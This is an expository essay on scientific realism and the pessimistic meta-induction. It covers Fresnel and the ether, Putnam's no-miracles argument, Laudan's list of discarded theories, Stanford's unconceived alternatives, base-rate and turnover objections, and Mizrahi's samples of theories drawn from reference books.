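# What Survives Scientific Revolutions: Structural Realism and the Pessimistic Meta-Induction

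## Scientific realism and the problem of discarded theories

In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel explained light as a wave in the ether, an elastic solid that he believed filled all of space. By the end of the century most physicists preferred the theory of James Clerk Maxwell, in which light is a disturbance of the electromagnetic field, and in the twentieth century they dropped the ether altogether. But physics students still use Fresnel's equations to calculate how much of a beam of light a pane of glass reflects and how much it lets through, and the answers are correct.

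Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about much of how it behaves. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what to conclude from cases like his. Scientific realism is the view that our most successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. The pessimistic meta-induction is the argument that, since scientists have had to give up so many successful theories, they will probably have to give up the present ones too. Structural realists try to reconcile these two positions. They believe what successful theories imply about the relations between things, but withhold belief from what the theories say about the nature of those things. On this view, Fresnel's equations lasted because the relations they describe are real, and the ether was only a picture of what stood in those relations.

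### The terms of the dispute

In this literature, a theory is a connected set of claims about some part of the world, usually including laws or equations, from which one can predict what an observer should see. Newton's laws of motion and his law of gravitation together form a theory. A theory's ontology is the list of the kinds of things and states that exist if the theory is true. For Newton's theory, these are bodies with mass, forces between them, and an absolute space and time in which the bodies move.

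An unobservable entity is one that nobody can perceive with the unaided senses, even in ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* classes planets and platypuses as observable, and proteins and protons as unobservable. Scientists use "observe" more loosely and say they have observed a protein if an instrument has detected it. Philosophers keep to the stricter usage because they want to distinguish what we can perceive from what we have to infer.

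Reference is the relation between a word and whatever it picks out. "Electron" refers if there are electrons. It is harder to judge whether a word refers when the people who used it had mistaken beliefs about the thing. In *What Is "Realism"?* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that nothing exactly fits the description of the electron that Niels Bohr used early in the twentieth century. But there are particles with the right charge and mass, and their flow is the electric current in a wire, which Bohr also attributed to electrons. Putnam thought we should give Bohr the benefit of the doubt and take him to have been talking about those particles. He would not do the same for the chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off, because nothing in present science comes close to playing its role.

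A claim is approximately true if it is close to the truth, even if it is strictly false. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, is wrong for anything that moves, but for a car doing 30 metres per second the error is about five parts in a thousand trillion. Closeness is easy to measure for numbers, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close "light is a wave in an elastic solid" comes to "light is a wave in an electromagnetic field", and attempts at a general definition have had little success. Karl Popper proposed ranking theories by their true and false consequences. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý each proved that, on his definition, one false theory can never be closer to the truth than another, so the definition cannot support the comparison realists wanted to make. Most realists now rely on informal accounts. In one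 common account, an old theory was approximately true if its equations are a limiting case of the new theory's, as Newton's are of Einstein's at low speeds.

A theory makes a novel prediction when it correctly predicts something its makers did not build it to fit. Newton built his theory of gravitation around the motions of bodies already known in his day. In 1846 astronomers used the theory to calculate where another planet should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and they found Neptune close to that spot.

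### The no-miracles argument

Putnam's best-known sentence on the subject, with which Bastianelli (2021) begins *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, recommends realism as the one philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The longer version in Putnam's paper goes roughly like this:

1. Physicists who use the theory of electrons make correct predictions about things we can observe, and biologists who use the theory of DNA do the same.
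2. If electrons and DNA molecules exist and behave more or less as those theories describe, the success is what we should expect.
3. If they do not exist, the success has no explanation, and we have to put it down to coincidence on an enormous scale.
4. An explanation is better than a coincidence, so we should believe that electrons and DNA molecules exist and that the theories are at least partly true of them.

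The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to diagnose measles from a rash and a fever. Someone who distrusts such inferences about unobservables can reject this step. Bas van Fraassen, the most influential critic of scientific realism in the last half-century, makes this point in an exchange, *What is Scientific Realism?* (Chakravartty and van Fraassen, 2018). He argues that even someone who accepts Putnam's sentence still needs inference to the best explanation to believe any particular theory.

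Van Fraassen also offers a rival, Darwinian explanation of science's success. Theories compete and scientists discard the failures, so it is no more surprising that the surviving theories work than that surviving species suit their surroundings. This explains why the theories in textbooks are successful, but it is less clear that it explains why any particular theory is, just as a strict audition explains why everyone in an orchestra can play but not how any one musician is able to.

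Novel prediction matters because it rules out some mundane explanations of a theory's success. When a theory fits facts that its makers already knew, they may have adjusted it to fit, whether or not it is true. Nobody adjusted Newton's theory to fit Neptune, which was discovered in 1846, and its success with Neptune cannot be why scientists kept it before then. Van Fraassen can still reply that the surviving theories are the ones that latched on to real regularities in nature, and that Neptune's motion is another instance of a regularity Newton had found. The realist then asks how a theory could capture regularities so reliably while being wrong about everything that lies behind them. Much of the disagreement is about whether that question needs an answer.

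Many realists now rest their case on predictions of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports that the philosopher Alan Musgrave thinks no other version of the argument has a chance of working, and that Stathis Psillos would exclude theories without novel successes from the discussion. This restriction excuses realists from defending old theories that merely fitted the known facts, but they must still account for the ether theory of light and the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, both of which made novel predictions.

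Following Richard Boyd, another American realist, Putnam also wanted realism to explain a habit of scientists. If only observable results mattered, a new theory would just need to reproduce the old one's correct predictions, which it could do in many ways. In practice, scientists look for a new theory that also yields the old laws as a limiting case, even though this is often the hardest way to reproduce those predictions. Boyd's explanation is that the old laws were approximately true, so a theory that did not preserve them in this way would probably be false. The survival of old equations was therefore part of the case for realism before anyone used it to defend a more cautious view.

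### Four positions

Musgrave, in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, reduces scientific realism to the claim that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. Longer statements usually hold that the world scientists study exists independently of anyone's mind, that their claims about it are literally true or false, and that in the best cases those claims amount to knowledge, whether or not the things in question are observable. Realists do not claim certainty. Most concede that even our best theories are probably false in some detail, so they need the notion of approximate truth. Most also limit their belief to well-established theories.

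Van Fraassen set out constructive empiricism in 1980. He agrees with the realist that claims about unobservable things, such as "there are particles too small to see", are literally true or false, whereas some instrumentalists of the early twentieth century denied that such claims had any literal meaning. He disagrees with the realist about what to believe. In his view, to accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, and one can believe this while staying agnostic about the rest. A realist and a constructive empiricist could both use Maxwell's equations every day and never disagree about a result, although only the realist would be committed to the existence of the electromagnetic field.

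Constructive empiricists argue that believing a theory is empirically adequate claims less than believing it is true and predicts just as much, so no observation could ever favour the extra belief. Critics reply that this agnosticism gives up any explanation of why the phenomena are as they are. They also doubt that the limits of human eyesight should determine what one believes. The rejection of the ether is not a problem for constructive empiricists, since they were never committed to its existence.

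A selective realist believes only those parts of a theory that produced its success. Philip Kitcher, for example, separates a theory's "working posits", which contribute to its explanations and predictions, from its idle parts. When a successful theory is replaced, the selective realist expects the discarded parts to have been idle. Because it is easy to call them idle in hindsight, critics have pressed selective realists to show that they can tell working parts from idle ones without looking at what later scientists kept.

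Structural realism distinguishes the relations a theory describes from the nature of whatever stands in them. Its epistemic version holds that structure is all we can know of the unobservable world, while its ontic version holds that structure is what fundamentally exists. The two versions face different difficulties, but both predict that structure will outlast the things scientists have used to picture it.

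### From the bankruptcy of science to Worrall

The worry about discarded theories caused public controversy in Paris in the 1890s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the controversy through the magazines of the time. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that some of his own century's science would one day look the way medieval scholasticism looked to his readers, unless the century was an exception, which nobody had a right to suppose. In 1895, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared that science was at least partly bankrupt, in an article about a visit to the Vatican.

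The physiologist Charles Richet and the chemist Marcelin Berthelot replied that science had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things, and so had not broken such a promise. Richet pointed out that in 1823 two researchers had declared it almost certain that no one would ever isolate the colouring matter of the blood, and that forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin. He thought science's record gave better grounds for optimism than for despair.

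Henri Poincaré, mathematician and physicist, gave a different answer in an address to the International Congress of Physics in Paris in 1900, and repeated it two years later in *Science and Hypothesis*. He wrote in the book that the man in the street sees "ruins piled upon ruins" and concludes that theories are worthless, but overlooks what is still useful in them. Fresnel's differential equations remain true after Maxwell, and Poincaré denied that this makes them mere recipes for prediction. He thought that they express relations between things, and that they remain true because those relations "preserve their reality". In his view, "motion" and the term that replaced it, "electric current", are both names for images that we put in place of objects we shall never see. He concluded in the book's introduction that theories "do not entirely perish", and that the true reality lies in the traces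 they leave.

Poincaré considered Sadi Carnot's work on heat engines his most striking example. Carnot reasoned from false hypotheses about heat, and physicists abandoned his ideas when they learned that heat can turn into work. Rudolf Clausius later returned to them, cut away the false parts "as one lops off dead branches", and arrived at the second law of thermodynamics. Poincaré thought we can know only relations, though he did not deny that there is more to the world.

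The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who had staked his career on atoms, objected to this even then. He agreed that some achievements survive every revolution but saw no reason to restrict them to equations. If the record of failure is a reason to distrust hypotheses about atoms, he argued, it is equally a reason to distrust equations, unless someone shows that equations in particular have lasted. By about 1910 the work of Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains suspended in a liquid, had persuaded most of the doubters that atoms exist, and the controversy died down. Poincaré had also warned that it would be rash to assume belief in electrons would never fall out of favor. More than a century later it has not, although what physicists believe about electrons has changed a great deal, and structural realists still have to account for entities that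 persist in this way.

Thomas Kuhn reopened the matter in 1962 with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers share a framework of concepts, standards and model problems, broken by revolutions in which they exchange it for another. Key terms change meaning in the process. On Kuhn's account, "mass" in Newton's physics and "mass" in Einstein's are different concepts, so it is confused to say that Einstein described the same thing as Newton more truly. This threatens realism more deeply than a list of failures does, because it leaves no sense in which a later theory could improve on an earlier one. Putnam's treatment of Bohr's electron was a reply to this threat. He saw that if the reply failed, and the entities of each generation turned out to be like phlogiston, people would eventually have to expect the same of their own.

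In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan argued that the historical record already counts against scientific realism. He listed successful theories whose central terms, we now think, refer to nothing. He also attacked the claim that later theories in a mature science preserve the relations in earlier ones as limiting cases, which is the claim structural realism depends on most. In 1989 John Worrall revived Poincaré's answer, again with Fresnel and Maxwell as the main example, and hoped it would accommodate both the no-miracles argument and the history of failed theories.

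The dispute bears on values because people, and now AI systems, have goals as well as beliefs about the world, and a later generation that revises an earlier one's conclusions may also revise its goals. Anyone who relies on those goals wants to know which will survive, and whether the reasons for expecting equations to survive also apply to values.

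## The pessimistic meta-induction, step by step

Putnam and Boyd presented realism as something like a scientific hypothesis. They thought it explains why science succeeds, so the success of science is evidence for it. Larry Laudan treated realism the same way, and reasoned that if the history of science can support it, that history can also count against it. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, he argued that the history does count against realism.

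### What Laudan attacked

Laudan assembled his target from the writings of several realists, chiefly Putnam, Boyd and William Newton-Smith, and admitted that probably none of them held all of it. He called it convergent epistemological realism. It consists of five theses:

1. Theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and later ones are closer to the truth than earlier ones about the same subject.
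2. The terms in those theories refer: the world contains things much like the ones the theories describe.
3. Later theories preserve the relations and the apparent referents of earlier theories, which become limiting cases of them.
4. New theories explain why the old ones were successful, insofar as they were.
5. If all of this is true, science ought to succeed. No other explanation of its success is as good, so the success confirms theses 1 to 4.

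Most of the paper is about how success is connected to reference and approximate truth. The realist needs truth to lead to success, since otherwise it could not explain success, and needs success to be a sign of truth, since otherwise nobody could infer truth from success.

Laudan denied that reference leads to success. A theory can be about real things and get most of the details wrong. In the eighteenth century the atomic theory of chemistry did so badly that most chemists gave it up, even though atoms exist. Continents do move, but Alfred Wegener's theory of their movement failed for about thirty years before geologists accepted a heavily modified version in the 1960s.

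Laudan also doubted that approximate truth leads to success. On a definition in the spirit of Popper's proposal, a theory is approximately true whenever it implies more truths than falsehoods. Such a theory could have failed every test so far, because all its true consequences might be untested.

Laudan's objection to the third thesis bears directly on structural realism. On his definition, an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory's ontology includes everything in the old one's. Einstein's relativity has no ether, so a theory of the ether's density cannot be a limiting case of it, however many equations survive. Laudan remarked that "closet positivists" might be content to keep only the mathematical relations, whereas a genuine realist must want the ontology as well. Eight years later Worrall defended almost exactly the position Laudan dismissed, except that he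 took the relations to be real.

Laudan thought the fourth thesis gratuitous. He argued that scientists should prefer the theory with more confirmed consequences, whether or not it explains why its rival did well. He also accused realists of a double standard over the fifth thesis. They expect a scientific theory to make novel predictions as well as explain the facts it was invented to explain. But philosophers devised realism to explain the success of science, and Laudan could find no novel prediction that anyone had drawn from it.

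### The list

To show that success is not a sign of truth, Laudan needed successful theories that were not even approximately true. He set a fairly low bar for success: a theory had to explain a variety of things and lead to confirmed predictions. He thought a much stricter standard would leave realists with hardly any success to explain. To identify the theories that were not approximately true, he looked at reference. If there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes could be close to the truth, however well it had done in experiments. So a successful theory whose central terms refer to nothing is a case of success without approximate truth. Laudan named twelve:

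- the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, which supposedly carried the planets round
- the humoral theory of medicine, in which illness is an imbalance among the body's fluids
- the effluvial theory of static electricity, in which electrified bodies give off a fine invisible matter
- catastrophist geology, with a flood that covered the whole earth
- the phlogiston theory of chemistry
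- the caloric theory of heat
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital force theories of physiology, in which living bodies depend on a force that lifeless matter lacks
- the electromagnetic ether
- the optical ether
- the theory of circular inertia, in which a body left to itself keeps moving in a circle
- theories of spontaneous generation, in which living things arise from lifeless matter

Laudan wrote that he could extend the list "ad nauseam", and guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, there were "half a dozen" whose terms do not. He gave no count to support this ratio.

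He also had examples that do not depend on reference. Many geological theories before the 1960s held that continents do not move sideways. These theories were successful, and continents exist, but hardly anyone today would call that claim nearly true. Chemists in the 1920s also had success with theories that treated the atomic nucleus as uniform throughout. Philosophers have paid these cases less attention than the ether, which is a pity, because realists cannot answer them by arguing about what a word refers to.

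### Two arguments from one list

Readers often take the list as grounds for a forecast. Newton-Smith stated such a forecast in the same year as Laudan's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought there was inductive support for expecting that people will find any given theory to be false within, say, 200 years of its proposal. (He remained a realist, because he thought false theories could still be getting nearer the truth.) Spelled out, the inductive argument goes like this:

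1. Many past theories were successful.
2. Most of them turned out to be false about what the world contains.
3. Present theories are successful in the same way, and nothing else about them makes them more likely to be true.
4. So most present successful theories are probably false about what the world contains.

Laudan never drew this conclusion. He ended his paper by warning that nothing in it rules out a realist account of science in principle. Roush (2012), in *Pessimistic Induction*, describes his argument as "not strictly an induction", because his examples serve to falsify a general claim that realists had made. The counterexample argument can be set out as follows:

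1. According to the realist, a theory's success is good reason to believe that it is approximately true, because the success would otherwise be a miracle.
2. A theory whose central terms refer to nothing is not approximately true.
3. A few theories were successful by any standard a realist would accept, although their central terms refer to nothing.
4. If their success was not a miracle, it has some explanation other than approximate truth.
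5. So, without some further reason, nobody can infer from a present theory's success that it is approximately true.

The argument removes the main reason Putnam and Boyd gave for thinking that present theories are true, but it does not show that they are false.

The argument uses present physics to show that there is no ether and then casts doubt on present physics, which may seem odd. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, deals with this by reading the argument as a reductio, which assumes a claim to show that it undermines itself. Suppose that successful present theories are approximately true. Then the ether theory of light was not, since present physics has no ether. But the ether theory was also successful. So success does not show that a theory is approximately true, and success was the realist's reason for the initial assumption.

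Most of the replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are to the inductive argument. Laudan did not choose his theories at random, and most of them are old. There is no agreed way to count theories, so a ratio of six to one means little. The forecast also leaves out the evidence for each present theory, though general relativity has far more evidence behind it than the crystalline spheres ever had. Other objections are statistical and concern base rates and the growth of science.

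The counterexample argument stands even if all these objections are right, because a counterexample does not have to be typical. We can know that Fresnel's theory worked without knowing how many theories there have ever been. Better evidence for present theories may be a good reason to trust them, but it does not explain how physicists who believed in an ether made such good predictions.

Moti Mizrahi gives a more relevant reply. He argues that success might be a reliable sign of truth even though a few false theories have succeeded, just as flying is characteristic of birds even though kiwis cannot fly. If a realist claims only that success is a reliable sign, I don't see how two or three exceptions could refute the claim.

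But Putnam's no-miracles argument rests on a stronger claim, that a false theory's success would have no explanation at all. If the success of the ether theory has an ordinary explanation, the realist has to say why the success of present theories could not have the same kind of explanation.

The encyclopedia also objects that on this reading the argument doesn't need history, since a single counterexample from any period would be enough. That is true but hardly a defect, because scientists usually discover that a successful theory was false by replacing it, so the past is the natural place to look for counterexamples.

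### Which cases survive a stricter standard

Realists first responded to the counterexamples by raising the standard for success. Psillos counts a theory as successful only if it made novel predictions and belonged to a mature field.

A novel prediction, in Psillos's sense, can concern something already familiar. People knew about the tides long before Newton, but his theory accounts for them and he did not use them to construct it. Psillos gives extra weight to predictions of things nobody had yet observed, because they expose a theory to a greater risk of refutation.

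He borrows Boyd's idea of a "take-off point" as his criterion for maturity. A field reaches this point when rival theorists share settled background beliefs that limit what any of them can seriously propose. In the study of heat, those beliefs included Newton's mechanics, the impossibility of perpetual motion, and the principle that heat flows only from warm bodies to cold ones.

Much of Laudan's list fails these tests. Psillos excludes humoral medicine and the effluvial theory as immature, and doubts that the crystalline spheres or circular inertia had any genuine success. Humoral medicine is an especially poor case. As Roush notes, it lasted for many centuries, but its practitioners had only remedies such as herbs and bloodletting against the plague. Catastrophist geology, vital forces and spontaneous generation also look weak, since their defenders mostly used them to explain existing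 observations. The vibratory theory of heat is a puzzling entry because it is close to present physics if the vibrations are those of a body's own particles. It belongs on the list only if the theory held that something like an ether was vibrating.

The optical ether and caloric pass both tests, as Psillos concedes. Fresnel's theory implied that the shadow of a round disc would have a bright spot in the middle, and experimenters found it. Laudan wrote, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to derive the correct law for the propagation of sound in air. The electromagnetic ether belongs to the same mature physics as the optical one. Phlogiston is harder to place. Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers each include it in a newer list of false theories behind impressive predictions, but a realist could say that chemistry had not yet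 reached its take-off point.

Laudan had already objected to the appeal to maturity. He noted that some realists defined a mature science as one in which old theories survive as limiting cases of new ones, which makes it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories. Psillos's definition avoids this problem, because one can check which beliefs the researchers of a period shared without knowing what came later. Laudan also complained that realists had promised to explain why science in general succeeds, and that immature sciences have succeeded too. Realists can concede part of this point. If a theory succeeded only in fitting known facts, its success can be explained by the fact that people adjusted it to fit them.

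The stricter standard considerably weakens the inductive argument, since three or four cases are weak evidence for a forecast about all of science. It weakens the counterexample argument much less, because a few good cases are enough for that argument. Critics have also found new cases that meet the standard. The lists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionized helium and Arnold Sommerfeld's prediction of the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, both from twentieth-century physics. These cases resemble the motionless continents more than the ether, because the theories referred to real things, such as electrons, but described them wrongly. Psillos himself says that this standard is not enough, and he goes on to argue that the caloric theory's successes did not depend on heat being a fluid. For the ether, he argues that later physicists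 kept the general dynamical theory and gave up mainly the elastic-solid models, and that we can plausibly take "ether" to have referred to the electromagnetic field.

### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford shifted attention from discarded theories to the people who devised them. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), he argues that the most substantial threat to realism is that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives to the theories they had.

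This matters because scientists often argue by elimination. In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl describe how researchers develop a set of hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and infer that the best one is probably true. A detective who suspects the butler because everyone else in the house has an alibi reasons in the same way, and will be wrong if the murderer came from outside. The danger is greatest with things too small, slow or distant to perceive, because we have few other ways to check.

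Philosophers had long discussed a more extreme possibility, that every theory has a rival which no evidence could ever distinguish from it. Stanford argued in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that there are few convincing examples of such rivals and that the sceptic does not need them. It is enough if, when scientists accept a theory, their evidence equally supports another theory that nobody has thought of. Later evidence may decide between those two theories, but scientists may then be in the same position with the winner and a third theory.

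Stanford's best-known example is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin supposed that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply and collect in the reproductive cells, then direct growth in the offspring. Dormant gemmules would explain how a child could resemble a grandparent in a way that neither parent does. Gemmules from altered parts of the body would explain how children could inherit characteristics that their parents had acquired during life, as Darwin believed they did. He called the hypothesis provisional in public, but in private he was sure of it. He told his friend Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn, "it will, thank God, at some future time reappear".

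In pangenesis, the parent's body produces the material that makes the child's body similar. Darwin did not consider that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, like two prints from one negative. Modern genetics is a theory of this second kind. Such a theory could explain the grandparent case just as well, because the parent could carry the material for a trait and pass it on without developing the trait. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory along these lines in the 1870s, after he transfused blood between rabbits and found no sign of circulating gemmules. He called the total stock of hereditary germs the "stirp", and reasoned that it must contain far more than ever develops, because people transmit ancestral peculiarities that they do not have themselves. According to Novick and Scholl, Darwin failed to see that this was a serious competitor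 even when Galton presented it to him.

Pangenesis would be a poor addition to Laudan's list, since it had no striking predictive success. That does not hurt Stanford's argument, because his premise is that Darwin, a very able scientist, thought of only one kind of theory when his evidence supported two. So the greater success of present theories is not an adequate reply to Stanford. Present scientists may have much better theories than Darwin's and still be no better than he was at imagining alternatives.

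Stanford's argument is still an induction from past scientists to present ones, who may differ in relevant ways. Roush argues that scientists keep inventing new methods of investigation, so their predecessors' failures are weak evidence about their own reliability. Others have suggested that a modern scientific community is less likely than an individual to overlook a serious alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy further objects that an unconceived theory would not be much of a threat to realism if it kept most of what the present theory says. Stanford therefore has to show that the overlooked theories were radically different, which requires some of the same historical evidence of upheaval that Laudan needs.

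Novick and Scholl dispute the example. They say that Darwin may have believed in pangenesis, but biologists in general did not. The critic George Henry Lewes admired how the theory grouped facts together but did not accept it, because nobody had shown that gemmules existed. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino complained that it piled one unknown element on another. Both wanted independent evidence that a cause is real and can do what the theorist claims before anyone uses it as an explanation. Later geneticists came much closer to meeting this demand when they traced inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids. If biologists seldom rely on elimination alone, Stanford's argument applies to fewer of their theories than he thinks. This is a good defence of genetics, but it covers only biology, and physicists may find it harder to get evidence for an unobservable entity beyond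 its success in explaining things.

The example is also awkward for structural realists. Worrall's argument is about fundamental physics, and Darwin's theory of heredity had no equations for a later theory to keep.

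## Whether the history of science supports the induction: probabilities and counts

The forecast version of the pessimistic meta-induction depends on numbers like Laudan's guess of six failures for every survivor. Philosophers have since asked what such a ratio would prove if it were right, and a few have tried to estimate it more accurately.

### Base rates

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use a medical test to explain what they think is wrong with the main arguments on both sides of the realism debate. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease, and that a test for it comes out positive for everyone who has the disease and for 5% of people who do not. Out of a thousand people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them is ill. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of being ill. Anyone who concludes that she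 is almost certainly ill has ignored the base rate, which is the share of people who have the disease.

Success can be treated as a test for truth. Suppose 1% of 1,000 theories are true, and that every true theory succeeds, as do 5% of the false ones. That makes 10 true successes and about 50 false ones, so only about 17% of the successful theories are true. If half of the theories were true, there would be 500 true successes and 25 false ones, and about 95% of the successful theories would be true. When every true theory succeeds, the share of successful theories that are true is t / (t + f(1 − t)), where t is the share of all theories that are true and f is the share of false theories that succeed.

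| True theories among 1,000 | True theories that succeed | False theories that succeed | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

In every row, true theories always pass the test and 95% of false theories fail it. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, concluded that realists do not need to dispute Laudan's history. If 8 theories in 1,000 were true, about 50 false ones would pass the same test, which gives roughly Laudan's ratio of six false successful theories to one true one. So a historian who found that ratio might have discovered only that true theories used to be rare. A realist can add that they have since become common, in which case most successful theories today are true even though most past ones were false.

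Lewis thought that anyone trying to show that success is a bad test of truth would have to take a random sample of false theories and find that many of them had succeeded. He thought that finding out whether history favours realism would require "a thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful", and he found it understandable that nobody had attempted one.

Colin Howson had already raised the same objection to the no-miracles argument. Realists reason that false theories rarely succeed, so the theory of electrons, which has succeeded, is very probably true. But in the first row of the table, false theories rarely succeed, and a successful theory is still probably false. Magnus and Callender give an example where the realist's reasoning seems to work. A true theory has a 95% chance of success, a false theory has a 5% chance, and current theories have a 90% chance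 overall, so a successful current theory is 99.7% likely to be true. But these figures are consistent only if about 94% of current theories are true to start with, which is more or less what the realist wanted to prove.

Doctors often have other ways to find out how common a disease is, and they can wait to see who develops symptoms. There is no comparable later sign that a theory is true. Magnus and Callender argue that if realists have an independent reason to think that many of our theories are true, they do not need the no-miracles argument, and that if they have no such reason, the argument assumes what their opponents deny.

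They think this also explains why the debate has lasted so long. Anti-realists look for more false theories that succeeded, while realists raise the standard of success so that fewer false theories meet it. Neither side can supply the base rate, because nobody knows how to count theories. It is unclear, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were.

Raising the standard can help a good deal, though. If only one false theory in a thousand could make a striking novel prediction, and every true theory made one, then even if only 1% of theories were true, about 91% of those that made such predictions would be true. A realist who relies on novel predictions can therefore accept a fairly low base rate of true theories. But nobody has measured how often false theories make such predictions.

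### Explanation instead of frequency

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, replies that Laudan's argument need not be statistical. If a few good counterexamples undermine the claim that truth explains success, the number of failed theories in the journals does not matter.

Saatsi also doubts that there is a base rate to find. It would depend on how many theories have been both false and unsuccessful, and there is no obvious way to decide which theories to count. The group might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in print. Suppose scientists published a million more false theories, all of them unsuccessful. The share of theories that are true would fall, and so would the share of false theories that succeed. But the share of successful theories that are true would not change, since none of the new theories would be successful. The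 two numbers in the base-rate objection therefore depend on an arbitrary choice about which failures to count, which is a good reason not to make realism depend on either of them.

Saatsi concedes that the number of failures does matter in one way. If scientists tried enough theories, a few would succeed by luck, and realists would have no miracle to explain. Saatsi thinks realists assume, reasonably or not, that scientists have tried far fewer theories than that.

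In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, John Worrall defends both arguments on similar grounds. He says that the critics have refuted versions nobody should have taken seriously. He never thought of realism as an explanation of the success of science in general. For him, the no-miracles intuition is a reaction to a particular theory that makes a surprising and correct prediction, as Fresnel's theory did with the bright spot. Worrall borrows a more everyday example from Poincaré. Kepler noticed that the positions Tycho Brahe had recorded for a planet all lay on one ellipse, and he inferred that the planet moved along it. It never occurred to him that Tycho might have observed the planet only when it happened to cross that ellipse. Empiricists accept Kepler's inference too, and Worrall thinks they rely on much the same intuition.

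Magnus and Callender want philosophers to replace "wholesale" arguments about all of science with "retail" ones about particular things, such as the evidence that convinced physicists that atoms exist. Worrall is happy to do so, but he points out that someone who argues for a particular theory from its predictions still has to defend the idea that its success would otherwise be an incredible coincidence.

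*On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* warns that treating the no-miracles argument as an inference to the best explanation narrows the argument's audience and makes it harder for the realist to answer the pessimistic induction.

A non-statistical argument also has a drawback for pessimists, because it gives no probability that any present theory is false. For those who want one, Saatsi adds a statistical argument as a second step, after the counterexamples have shown that success is not a reliable sign of truth. To resist that step, realists have to find a relevant difference between present and past theories.

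### The turnover fallacy

Marc Lange noticed another way the forecast can go wrong, which Saatsi illustrates with a company whose board has ten members. You join the board and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in the past ten years, so you expect that you and most of your colleagues will soon be gone. But perhaps nine of the directors have been there all along, and the tenth seat has changed hands about every two weeks.

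In a hypothetical case with ten fields of science, nine adopt a true theory at the start and keep it. The tenth replaces its theory 100 times, so it has held 101 theories, all false. Scientists in the ten fields have then held 110 theories and discarded 100, or 91%. All the discarded theories come from the tenth field, and at any moment nine of the ten theories in force are true.

Lange concluded that the pessimist needs a stronger premise: at most moments in the past, most of the theories people then accepted were false. A count of false theories over the whole of history cannot establish this. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, replies that Laudan took his examples from physics, chemistry, astronomy, geology and other fields, so the failures were not confined to a few fields. That rules out the extreme case in which all the failures came from a single field.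 But twelve examples, some of them ancient, are compatible with a great many theories having been adopted and never abandoned.

Saatsi replies that Lange's objection is about replacement, whereas the pessimist's conclusion is about falsity. A false theory can stay in the textbooks forever. If success is not a sign of truth, the only thing in favour of the nine stable theories in the example is their age, and when Saatsi wrote, he knew of no version of the no-miracles argument in which age counts as evidence.

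### Sampling theories from reference books

Moti Mizrahi attempted a survey like the one Lewis thought too difficult. In 2013 he searched reference works for entries about theories and drew 40 at random. By his count, scientists still accepted 29, had abandoned 6 and were debating 5. *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* repeats the exercise with theoretical posits, meaning the entities and states that theories introduce. Mizrahi searched an Oxford dictionary of chemistry, one of physics, and a companion to the history of modern science, and found 1,046 entries. Of the 40 he drew, he counts 32 as accepted, 5 as debated, and 3 as abandoned: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis.

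A random sample is fairer than a list compiled to make a point, but a sample drawn from a dictionary represents only that dictionary. People use a dictionary of chemistry to look up current terms, so its editors have little reason to include every idea that chemists have dropped. Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries do cover discarded theories such as phlogiston and caloric, but these are among the most famous failures, and obscure ones are much less likely to have entries.

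Mizrahi also ignores the age of theories. A theory from the 1990s has had little time to fail, so its survival is weak evidence of how long theories last. The entries aren't independent either. The accepted posits include the ion, the ion pair, the radical ion, counterions and the ion atmosphere, and if there were no ions, all five would be wrong. Some of the sorting is also odd. For example, Mizrahi puts "jumping genes" among the debated posits, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them.

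The more basic problem is that he did not select theories for having made novel predictions. Realists have said they will defend only theories that made such predictions, and it is unclear how many of the 40 did.

In the same paper, Mizrahi also draws 50 results from a search for the word "posit" in life-science articles published since 1982. He finds 32 current posits in them and notes that this is far more than the twelve items on Laudan's list. The comparison shows very little, because articles from recent decades naturally discuss things scientists currently believe in, and Laudan never claimed his list was complete.

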